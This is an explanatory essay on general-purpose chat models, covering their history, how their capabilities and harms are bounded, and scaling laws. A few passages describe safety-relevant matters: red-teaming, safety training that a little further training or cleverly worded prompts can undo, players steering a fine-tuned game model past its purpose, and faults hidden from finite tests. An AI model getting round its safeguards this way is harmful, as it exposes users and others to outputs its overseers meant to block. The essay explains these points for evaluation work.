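# General-purpose chat models and the limits of what AI systems can do and what harm they can cause

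## From single-task language systems to general-purpose chat models

A chat model is a language model that people use through open conversation. Given requests in ordinary words, the same model can translate a text, summarize a contract, write a working computer program or write a convincing fraudulent email, without anyone building a new system for each task. Most earlier language software was task-specific, meaning that a team built and tested each system for one defined job, such as translation or spam filtering.

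This change affects what anyone can know about a system before people use it. The builder of a spam filter knows what goes in (emails), what comes out (spam or not spam) and, after some testing, how often the filter is wrong. The builder can therefore roughly estimate the limits of what the filter can do and the harm it can cause. A chat model accepts any request, so people have to investigate to find its limits. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University survey, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) found it easier to reason about the effects of a specific system on specific users than about those of a model that people could adapt to many unforeseen purposes.

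### Building a system for one task

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan set out to build a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They took reviews from an online archive and kept only those with a star or numerical rating, which gave them the correct labels without labelling by hand. They then randomly selected 700 positive and 700 negative reviews and deleted the ratings from the text so that the program had only the words to go on.

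The general method is supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples that come with correct answers. Pang and colleagues reduced each review to a record of which words occurred in it, out of a vocabulary of 16,165. One of the three learning algorithms they tried, Naive Bayes, shows how a label comes out of such a record. For each label c it computes

score(c) = P(c) × P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c) × … × P(wₙ | c)

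where P(c) is the share of training reviews with that label, w₁ to wₙ are the words in the new review, and P(w | c) measures how common a word is among training reviews with that label. The program outputs the label with the higher score. A review containing "worst" and "waste" scores higher as negative because those words are commoner in negative reviews, and nobody has to write a rule to that effect. Two graduate students who drew up lists of telling words from intuition did much worse. Counting the words on their lists gave the right label for 58% and 64% of reviews, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

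A program can do well on the reviews it trained on by fitting their peculiarities, so those reviews make a poor test. Pang and colleagues therefore divided the 1,400 reviews into three equal parts, trained on two, and tested on the third, which was held out of training. They repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The best version labelled 82.9% of the held-out reviews correctly.

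A website that used the program to sort a thousand similar reviews could expect about 170 wrong labels. A wrong label is also the worst thing the program could produce, since it has only two possible outputs. But the error rate depends on how the program was tested. Half of the test reviews were positive, compared with about two thirds of the positive and negative reviews the team collected. The team also excluded lukewarm reviews. And 82.9% was the best of 23 results on the same reviews, so it slightly overstates the program's accuracy. A careful builder can deal with all of this because a task-specific system has a known place of use, from which the builder can draw fresh test examples.

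Building a separate system for each task is expensive. A film-review classifier is useless for translation, so a team that wants a translator has to start again with new examples, a new test, and usually a new design.

### One model under many tasks

By 2018 researchers had built a collection of such tasks, each with its own data. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) noted in *GLUE* that most language-understanding models of the day handled a single task. They combined nine tasks into one benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. One task again used film reviews, now with 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences. Others were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers uploaded their models' predictions to a website, which scored each task and averaged the results. Some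 tasks had very little training data (one had 634 examples), which favoured models that could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

Learning carried over to new tasks because of pretraining, which means training a model on a large body of ordinary text before any particular task comes up. The text needs no labels, because when a word is hidden from the model, that word is the correct answer. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained one model at Google in roughly this way. For each new task, they added a single output layer and continued training on that task's labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models set records on eleven tasks and raised the best GLUE score by 7.7 points to 80.5%. A little over a year after GLUE appeared, models had overtaken non-expert humans on it, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced a harder replacement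 in *SuperGLUE*.

Teams could now take on a new task without designing a new model for it, but they still needed labelled examples. Like earlier systems, each fine-tuned copy was limited to one task, and a held-out test measured how well it did that task. But the shared base introduced a new worry. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that every system built on a pretrained model inherits that model's flaws.

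### Tasks stated in words

The next step did away with fine-tuning, and it relied on a property of next-word prediction that is easy to miss. A language model in the strict sense, as Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, defines it, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or characters) and predicts the next one. Run over and over, with each new token added to the end of the sequence, it produces text. Hao's example of a prompt, the text that a user supplies, is this:

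*The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:*

Something has to come next. In text that people have written, words like these nearly always precede an Italian sentence with the same meaning. A model that predicts such text well must therefore give a high probability to "I" (Italian for "the"), then to "gatti" (cats), and so on through "hanno visto i cani". The probability of a whole continuation w₁ … wₙ is

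p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

and for a good enough predictor this product is far larger for a correct translation than for an incorrect one or for a remark about the weather. Replace "Italian" with "French" in the prompt and the same model has a different task. Good prediction does not guarantee good answers, however. Training text contains falsehoods, as Hao points out, and a model can repeat them.

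Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested whether real text contains enough demonstrations of tasks for a model to learn from them. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to predict the next token in about 8 million web documents. They described existing systems as "narrow experts". A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), and the task can be written into the input as text. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:", the usual internet label for a short version, to the end. Without it, the average summary score dropped by 6.4 points.

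GPT-2 could do many tasks, but most of them badly. Its translations were poor, but the team was surprised that it could translate at all, because they had filtered non-English pages out of the training data. A later check found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, some of it in English sentences that quote a French phrase and then explain it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed uses the company could foresee, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition, and misuses such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It also included "other applications we can't yet anticipate" among the misuses. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of the model, then larger ones in stages.

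A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They observed that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit in the prompt (usually 10 to 100), without changing its parameters. The table gives translation scores in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with human translations.

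| System | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, example pairs in the prompt | 11.5 | 5 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-3, one example | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | 39.2 | 32.6 |
| Best system with supervised training that Brown and colleagues found | 35.0 | 45.6 |

GPT-3, given 64 examples, translated French into English better than the best specialised system in the comparison, although Brown and colleagues suspected that better systems existed. It stayed far behind when translating English into French; 93% of the words in its training text were English. Its results on other tasks were just as uneven. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, more than a fine-tuned system that could look things up, but it scored only 44.3 on a test of answering questions in dialogue, where the record was 74.4.

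The practical change was still large, because anyone with access could now set up a new task by writing a few lines of text, with no training data. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to pick up tasks from a prompt or expected it to be able to, and that the smaller GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability.

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI and from Stanford and other universities met to discuss large language models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting without attributing remarks to individuals. One participant described GPT-3 as having a large "capability surface" that included summarising, conversation, search, coding and essay writing. The argument was that no one can anticipate all of the model's behaviour because it accepts arbitrary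 inputs, which makes it hard to list its uses and to ensure that they are safe. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021), a report on the workshop for Stanford, adds that users would probably discover further capabilities.

The argument rules out a complete list of behaviours, but someone might still establish a limit on a whole group of them, for example by showing that a model knows too little chemistry to help with any chemical task. The participants drew similar distinctions. Some thought certain uses were too risky for the methods then available, and contrasted detecting simple text patterns with running a suicide hotline. They also saw an advantage in OpenAI keeping GPT-3 on its own servers, where the company could restrict what customers did with it, and proposed red-teaming at scale, in which many testers deliberately search for inputs that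 make the model behave badly.

### Instructions, conversation and tools

GPT-3 continued text, which is not quite the same as doing what someone asks. A question on a web page may well be followed by another question instead of an answer, so GPT-3 could continue a user's question the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this mismatch in three steps, with help from about 40 contractors.

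1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This set contained about 13,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors made up.
2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model. On these rankings, for some 33,000 prompts, the team trained a separate reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
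3. The team then adjusted the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. When answers were supposed to use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise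 in a question.

Ouyang and colleagues did use a held-out test, with prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training. This is the nearest equivalent to the held-out film reviews. But the test measured which answers a small group of contractors liked, on requests from one company's early customers. Those requests were mostly unlike the tasks in GLUE. Contractors who sorted a sample of them put 45.6% under open-ended generation, such as writing a story, and 3.5% under classification, which includes labelling film reviews. A request to write a story has no single right answer against which to count errors.

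In November 2022 OpenAI released a model of this kind on a public website as ChatGPT. People who could not program and had not learned how to word prompts for GPT-3 could now give the model a task, look at the result and ask for corrections in the next message.

Since then, developers have connected chat models to tools. The model produces text that requests an action, such as searching the web or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle, with little supervision, until it reaches a goal or stops without reaching it. A chat model on its own can explain how to fix a faulty program, while an agent can open the files, make the fix, run the tests and try again if they fail. The user doesn't need a separate system for each of these jobs.

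### Capability, harm and bounds

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. GPT-3's French-to-English score of 39.2 is a capability in this sense, and the 64 examples in the prompt are among its conditions. The conditions also include any tools the model has, so a capability belongs to the model and its tools together. For example, a model that gets long multiplications wrong may get them right with a calculator. The report therefore distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

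Harm is damage to people or to what they value, such as an injury or the loss of someone's savings. It depends on much more than the model. Suppose a chat model can write an email that passes for a bank's own. If the bank's security staff use this capability to train employees, nobody is worse off. If a thief uses the same capability, the harm depends on how many customers receive the email, whether their spam filters catch it, how many believe it, and whether the bank refunds the money.

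A bound is a justified statement of the most or least a system can do, or the most or least harm it can cause. "This filter blocks at most one genuine email in a thousand" is a bound only if good evidence supports it.

A lower bound is evidence that a system can do at least a certain amount, and one reliable success is enough to establish it. GPT-2's score of 11.5 BLEU is a lower bound. Radford and colleagues wrote that results without fine-tuning gave a baseline for what GPT-2 might do, and that they did not know where the ceiling was. GPT-3 scored 21.2 when translating from French with an instruction alone, but this was not its limit, because adding a single example to the prompt raised the score by 12.5 points. Finding the prompts, tools or further training that bring out a model's best performance is known as elicitation.

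An upper bound is evidence that a system's abilities or failure rate do not exceed some limit. The film-review classifier's design limits it to outputting one of two labels. Its error rate can also be bounded statistically. If its 1,400 test reviews count as independent draws from the reviews it will classify in use, a standard calculation at 95% confidence puts the rate at no more than about 19%. A chat model's design sets no comparable limit, since it can output almost any text, and its error rate cannot be bounded in the same way because its future requests are not draws from any known collection.

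### Chat models and agents in December 2026

Current chat models work with images and sound as well as text, search the web, and write and run programs. Many also produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps most with mathematics, science and software. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. As of December, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Models reached gold-medal standard on mathematical olympiad problems in 2025 and have since settled famous conjectures that had been open for decades. Performance was still uneven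 in February, when leading systems could fail to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work.

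## Why generality makes limits harder to state

With a person, skill at olympiad mathematics would be good evidence of an ability to count the objects in a picture. With the leading AI systems of early 2026 it was not. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave an early account of why such models are hard to predict. Writing at the AI company Anthropic, they attributed four features to GPT-3 and other models of its kind:

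- Smooth general improvement: a model's average error at predicting text falls by a predictable amount as developers add parameters, data and computing power.
- Abrupt specific improvement: performance at one particular task can stay near zero through many sizes of model and then rise sharply.
- Open-ended inputs: people can enter text on any subject, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to make a request that calls for it.
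- Open-ended outputs: even when the request is fixed, the model's answer is hard to predict or control.

A model's average prediction error can fall smoothly even when its ability at a particular task improves abruptly. Suppose that one token in a million in a body of text is the answer to an addition problem. Prediction error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives equal probability to 1,000 possible answers has an error of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on each of those tokens. If a larger model adds perfectly, its error there drops to zero, but its average error over the whole text falls by only 6.9 millionths, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare the average to a season, which is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

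Both kinds of improvement concern capability, but Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful tendencies, such as producing abusive text, can also grow with model size. Open-ended inputs matter for both capability and harm, because an undiscovered ability may be dangerous. Open-ended outputs matter mainly for harm, because a reasonable question can get a false or offensive answer.

ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, accepted any typed sentence, but it mostly turned the user's own words into stock replies, so its makers had little reason to worry about hidden abilities. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended models had existed for decades by 2022, but they consider the capability of recent models and the range of subjects they cover to be new. Abilities can also improve abruptly as models get larger, so a tester who finds that a small model cannot do something has not shown that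 a larger one can't.

### What testers of task-specific systems could rely on

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem from law and public policy. It lists three properties that evaluations of task-specific systems had and evaluations of general-purpose models lack: a self-evident target, a proper scope, and reproducibility.

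The film-review classifier's builders trained it to label reviews, so they tested whether it labelled them correctly. Developers train a general-purpose model to predict the next token, but hardly anyone uses it for that. Evaluators therefore choose a broader ability, such as reasoning, write questions to represent it, and treat the score as evidence about the tasks people care about. Wang and colleagues consider this inference weak because the questions often bear little resemblance to real use.

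To scope a test properly, the tester has to know which inputs the system will receive. The classifier received film reviews, but the tester cannot know in advance what users will ask a chat model.

An evaluation is reproducible if another team with the same inputs, correct answers and scoring rule gets the same result. With a general-purpose model, the result also depends on the prompt, the tools and any further training, and teams choose these differently. Adding even one example to the prompt can change a score a lot, as it did when GPT-3 translated French. Others can still repeat a test if the team publishes its exact prompts and settings, but the score describes the model under those settings, and someone who uses the model differently may get very different results.

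Wang and colleagues add the "framing trap", a problem that better test questions would not solve. The term comes from earlier research on fairness and means studying a technology alone when the property in question belongs to a larger system of people, institutions and software. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) gives the example of treating a decision about a loan like a decision about whether to jail someone before trial. The same statistical method may serve in both cases, but the consequences for the person are entirely different.

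An evaluator of a task-specific system can include its setting, such as a bank or a court, in the evaluation. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluators who test the model by itself largely cannot avoid the trap. A laboratory test can establish that a model writes a convincing email in a bank's name, but not how much money the bank's customers will lose to such emails.

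This objection is stronger against claims about harm than against claims about capability. If good evidence showed that no prompt or tool could get a convincing email out of the model, nobody would have to study the bank's customers to rule out this fraud. Upper bounds on capability are valuable for that reason, but they are much harder to establish than lower bounds.

### More prompts than anyone can test

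The simplest way to establish an upper bound would be to try every input. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, and consider only prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, or roughly a short paragraph. The number of possible prompts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to test. If each token left only ten sensible choices for the next one, about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain. A tester running a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶.

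Testers therefore have to sample, as opinion pollsters do. If they draw prompts at random from a defined source, about 18,500 are enough to estimate a model's average failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the source contains a million prompts or 10⁴⁷⁰. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.

The estimate applies only to that source, however, and only to the average. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as

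E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how likely each task is to come up. For a chat model the users determine Q, and they change it whenever they find a new use. Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. A buyer would want to know which was which.

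To say anything about requests outside the sample, a tester has to assume that they resemble the requests inside it. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out how much an assumption of this kind can achieve. Suppose that a model will work in m settings, such as a school, a law firm and a pharmacy, and the tester wants to know its failure rate in each to within a margin ε. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow at least in proportion to m/ε². If the settings overlap, the tester can draw every prompt from one shared pool and reweight the results. A prompt that is twice as common in the pharmacy as in the pool, for instance, counts double towards the pharmacy's rate. The number of tests needed is then at most proportional to

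(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong estimate and V measures how much the settings differ from the best shared pool. If the requests in each setting spread evenly over half of the pool, V is at most 1. Testing 1,000 settings separately gives the same formula with 1,000 in place of 1 + V, so overlap of this kind reduces the work by a factor of about 500, leaving constants aside. But the tester has to know in advance how common each request is in each setting. For a newly released chat model, nobody does.

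Some safety claims cover every input, such as the claim that a model never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Wu and colleagues proved a negative result about such claims by comparing two programs, one that never fails and one that fails only on a hidden block of inputs. If each input is a string of 100 binary digits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. If the block contains 2 × 10¹⁵ of them, a tester who tries a hundred trillion inputs has at most about a one-in-six chance of hitting it. If every test misses the block, the two programs give identical test results. The faulty program can be simple, since it only has to check whether a number lies between two limits.

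A failure this rare would almost never happen by accident, but it matters when people search for it or when a single occurrence would be a disaster.

Knowing how a program works can make a small number of tests much more informative. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs that each check whether a chosen set of digits contains an odd number of ones. If such a program checks the wrong set, it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the fault only about once in a million times. For these programs, the similarity between tested and untested inputs can be proved mathematically. Wu and colleagues proved their negative result for simple logic circuits, and they expect similar results to hold for the neural networks behind chat models.

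### What it means to say that a model can do something

A failed test also needs interpreting, because a model can fail for reasons other than inability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. It counts as trying when an attempt at X is the best explanation of its output. To have the capability, it must succeed reliably on these attempts, over many test items, under at least one set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how the model picks each token.

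Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, a term that does not imply the model has intentions. The output should change when a part of the input that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when other parts change. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question. The answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it remains 57 when the numbers change, so the model was only repeating a number.

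On this definition, one failure does not refute a claim that a model can do something, partly because the output may not have been an attempt. A model that refuses to write a phishing email, for example, has not tried to write one. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly changes how often it tries harmful tasks and leaves its ability to do them in place. As evidence, they note that a little further training or a cleverly worded prompt often brings the behaviour back.

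A model may also fail because the test conditions were wrong, as when it fails with a bare instruction but succeeds after seeing an example. Even a model that reliably succeeds at a task can sometimes fail. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons for an isolated failure: chance variation in the output, an ambiguous question, or marking software that misreads the answer.

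Repeated attempts can separate some of these cases. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once but none every time. An employer would probably prefer the first model because it is dependable, while a criminal who can check the results and try again might well prefer the second because it can do more. Harding and Sharadin let the required level of reliability depend on the capability, since even one instance of something like hate speech may be a concern.

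A model can also answer correctly without having the ability a test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as the number of words the sentences shared. It did much worse on sentences written to make those shortcuts fail. Harding and Sharadin also cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised much of a public test of cause and effect. So a lower bound on what a model can do needs reliable success that luck, shortcuts and memory do not explain.

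The definition also explains why upper bounds are harder to establish. A tester can show that a model can do X by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, but showing that it can't means ruling out every such set, including those with prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a difficult case, in which training works so well that no prompt ever gets a model to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another approach, which defines capabilities by a model's internal computations. On this view, a model can add if some part of it computes sums, even if that part is never active. The practical question for safety is whether anyone could reactivate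 the ability, and tests of ordinary behaviour alone may not answer it.

### Mistaking failures for limits

Researchers have often treated an AI system's failures as limits on what it can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned language researchers against implying that the best systems were less capable than they were. Implying this amounts to claiming an upper bound on capability without evidence for it.

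Bowman gives the example of a valid experiment from 2017, in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. The additions did not fool people, but the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current systems.

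Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The delay greatly affected the results. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model, got 96% right.

Tests designed to defeat a model are also easy to misread. If test writers keep only the questions a model gets wrong, the model will score zero on the finished test however good it is. Such a test can reveal weaknesses, but the score does not measure how often the model fails in general.

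Bowman also thought exaggeration was a serious problem, and understood why researchers who worry about harm might want to stress a model's weaknesses. But a company that sees a system working well for its own purposes has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't work, and may then ignore them when they correctly say it is biased. Understating present abilities also leaves people less prepared for more capable systems.

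Bowman's remedy is a rule that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. There is no matching rule for successes. Bowman explains that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next but have no such reason to preserve failures.

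### Objections

Some readers will doubt that task-specific systems were ever as well bounded as this account suggests. COMPAS, for example, is a program that uses 137 facts about a defendant to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The news organisation ProPublica examined its predictions for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and found them inaccurate and racially biased. According to Ganguli and colleagues, who compared language models with COMPAS, it was right 66% of the time. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 45% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants would.

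The objection is partly right. Wang and colleagues describe the harms of a task-specific system as known, or at least foreseeable, to those who build and deploy it, but foreseeable harms can still occur in court. A fixed set of outputs does not limit what a judge does with a risk score, and researchers first described the framing trap in work on systems like COMPAS. Even so, ProPublica could count the errors because COMPAS made one kind of prediction and public records showed what happened afterwards, but no one could make a similar count for everything people ask of a chat model.

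Most people use a chat model through an application built for a purpose, and some applications restore the limits of a single-purpose system. If software sends film reviews to a chat model and discards every answer except "positive" and "negative", a wrong label is again the worst possible output. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems in which users choose from a fixed menu, which makes it possible to test every question. They distinguish a model's general abilities from what it can do in a particular deployment. A perfect filter on harmful outputs would remove the ability to produce them from the deployed system but leave it in the model, although real filters are imperfect.

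Restrictions on inputs or outputs limit what a general-purpose chat model can do, and a statement of purpose alone does not impose any. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play but let players type whatever they liked. Players found ways to make it discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities. Wang and colleagues likewise still class a model as general-purpose after fine-tuning for a single task. A medical chatbot that lets patients describe their symptoms in their own words is also hard to limit, because restricting them to a fixed menu would defeat its purpose.

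The comparison with people shows that exhaustive testing is too high a standard, since people are general too and nobody tests them exhaustively. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, on a few roads, and then licenses the learner to drive on all of them. But the examiner relies on long experience of how human skills go together. A learner who can merge into fast traffic can almost certainly recognise a red light. Chat models break such expectations, as the olympiad problems and the miscounted objects show. Licensing also depends on insurance, courts and the power to take a licence away. Finally, a fault in a popular model is more widespread than one driver's, because every copy has it.

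Researchers have begun to study how models' abilities are related. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a method that rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and subject knowledge. Running a model on many rated tasks produces a profile of its abilities, which researchers can compare with the demands of a task it has never attempted. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the method accurately predicts whether a model will succeed at a specific new task. This is some evidence for the assumption that a model will perform similarly on similar tasks. The method is more useful for choosing a model for a job than for ruling out a rare harmful answer, because a model that succeeds at nearly every task of a given kind can still fail badly at one.

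## Scaling experiments: what can be predicted before a model is trained

ADeLe predicts how an existing model will do on new tasks. Developers and governments also want forecasts before a model is trained, because once training ends, the money has been spent and any dangerous ability already exists. Researchers can forecast a model's average prediction error far more accurately than its abilities.

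### How a scaling law works

To fit a scaling law, researchers train several models of increasing size and measure each one's average prediction error, or loss, on text that they held out of training. They then look for a formula that connects size to loss. The formula that fits is a power law:

L(N) = a / N^α

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the models they have trained. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − α log N, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

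Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 3.00 and a model with 10 billion has a loss of 2.38. The tenfold increase in size multiplied the loss by about 0.79, which corresponds to an α of about 0.1. Under a power law, every further tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the developer can predict a loss of 1.89 at 100 billion parameters and 1.50 at 1 trillion without training either model. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, first by 0.62, then by 0.49 and then by 0.39.

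The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. After "She ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. Ganguli and colleagues note that this unpredictability sets a floor on the loss that is hard to estimate in advance. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and computing power to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve. When developers increase all three together, the loss stays very close to the line. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have confirmed such curves over a range in which the largest value is more than ten million times the smallest.

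Developers use scaling laws to work out how to reach a given loss with the least compute and to check whether a new technique still helps as models get larger. The laws also help with debugging, since a large model that does no better than a small one probably has a bug. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this predictability encouraged companies to invest in very large models, even though nobody could predict exactly what those models would do.

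A fitted scaling law holds only for the methods and data it was fitted to. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a forty-fourth of the computing power that the 2019 methods required for the same scores. The models were small and the measurements noisy, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models. But anyone who had extrapolated from 2019 models and computing budgets alone would have expected much slower progress.

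### Sudden gains at particular tasks

Performance at some tasks improves as smoothly as the loss does. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict film ratings, using a million ratings from about 6,000 people. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation, listed films they had rated, and ended with a film for the model to rate as that person would, from 1 to 5. The typical error (root mean square) fell steadily with model size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system achieved 0.82.

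Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend and found that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as GPT-3, to match the specialised system. They concluded that developers were unlikely to use language models in this way for several years. The forecast was useful for a spending decision, but it assumed that methods would not improve, and the researchers acknowledged that better algorithms could shift the trend.

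On other tasks, the scores of smaller models did not show how much better larger ones would do. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, scored 80%. The results were similar for Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects including history, mathematics and law. Guessing would give a score of 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a group of Google models, scores for writing programs made very small gains over a hundredfold range of sizes, then rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled.

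Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases of this kind. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance.

Researchers can easily mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in design, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance after seeing one worked example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM, a much larger model with 540 billion parameters, later did well above chance without that change.

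A technique's benefits can also emerge only at scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. A team that tried it only on small models to save money would have concluded that it didn't work.

An ability can appear at different model sizes. DeepMind's Chinchilla also did well on MMLU, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and similar computing power for training. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against treating any particular size as the threshold for an ability. For the same reason, a rule that models below a certain size are safe would become less reliable as training methods improved.

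### Predicting crime and producing abuse

Addition and film ratings are harmless tasks, so Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, as the COMPAS software does. They wanted to show that a troubling ability could develop unnoticed, and chose this task because its dangers were obvious. They stressed that nobody should use language models for it.

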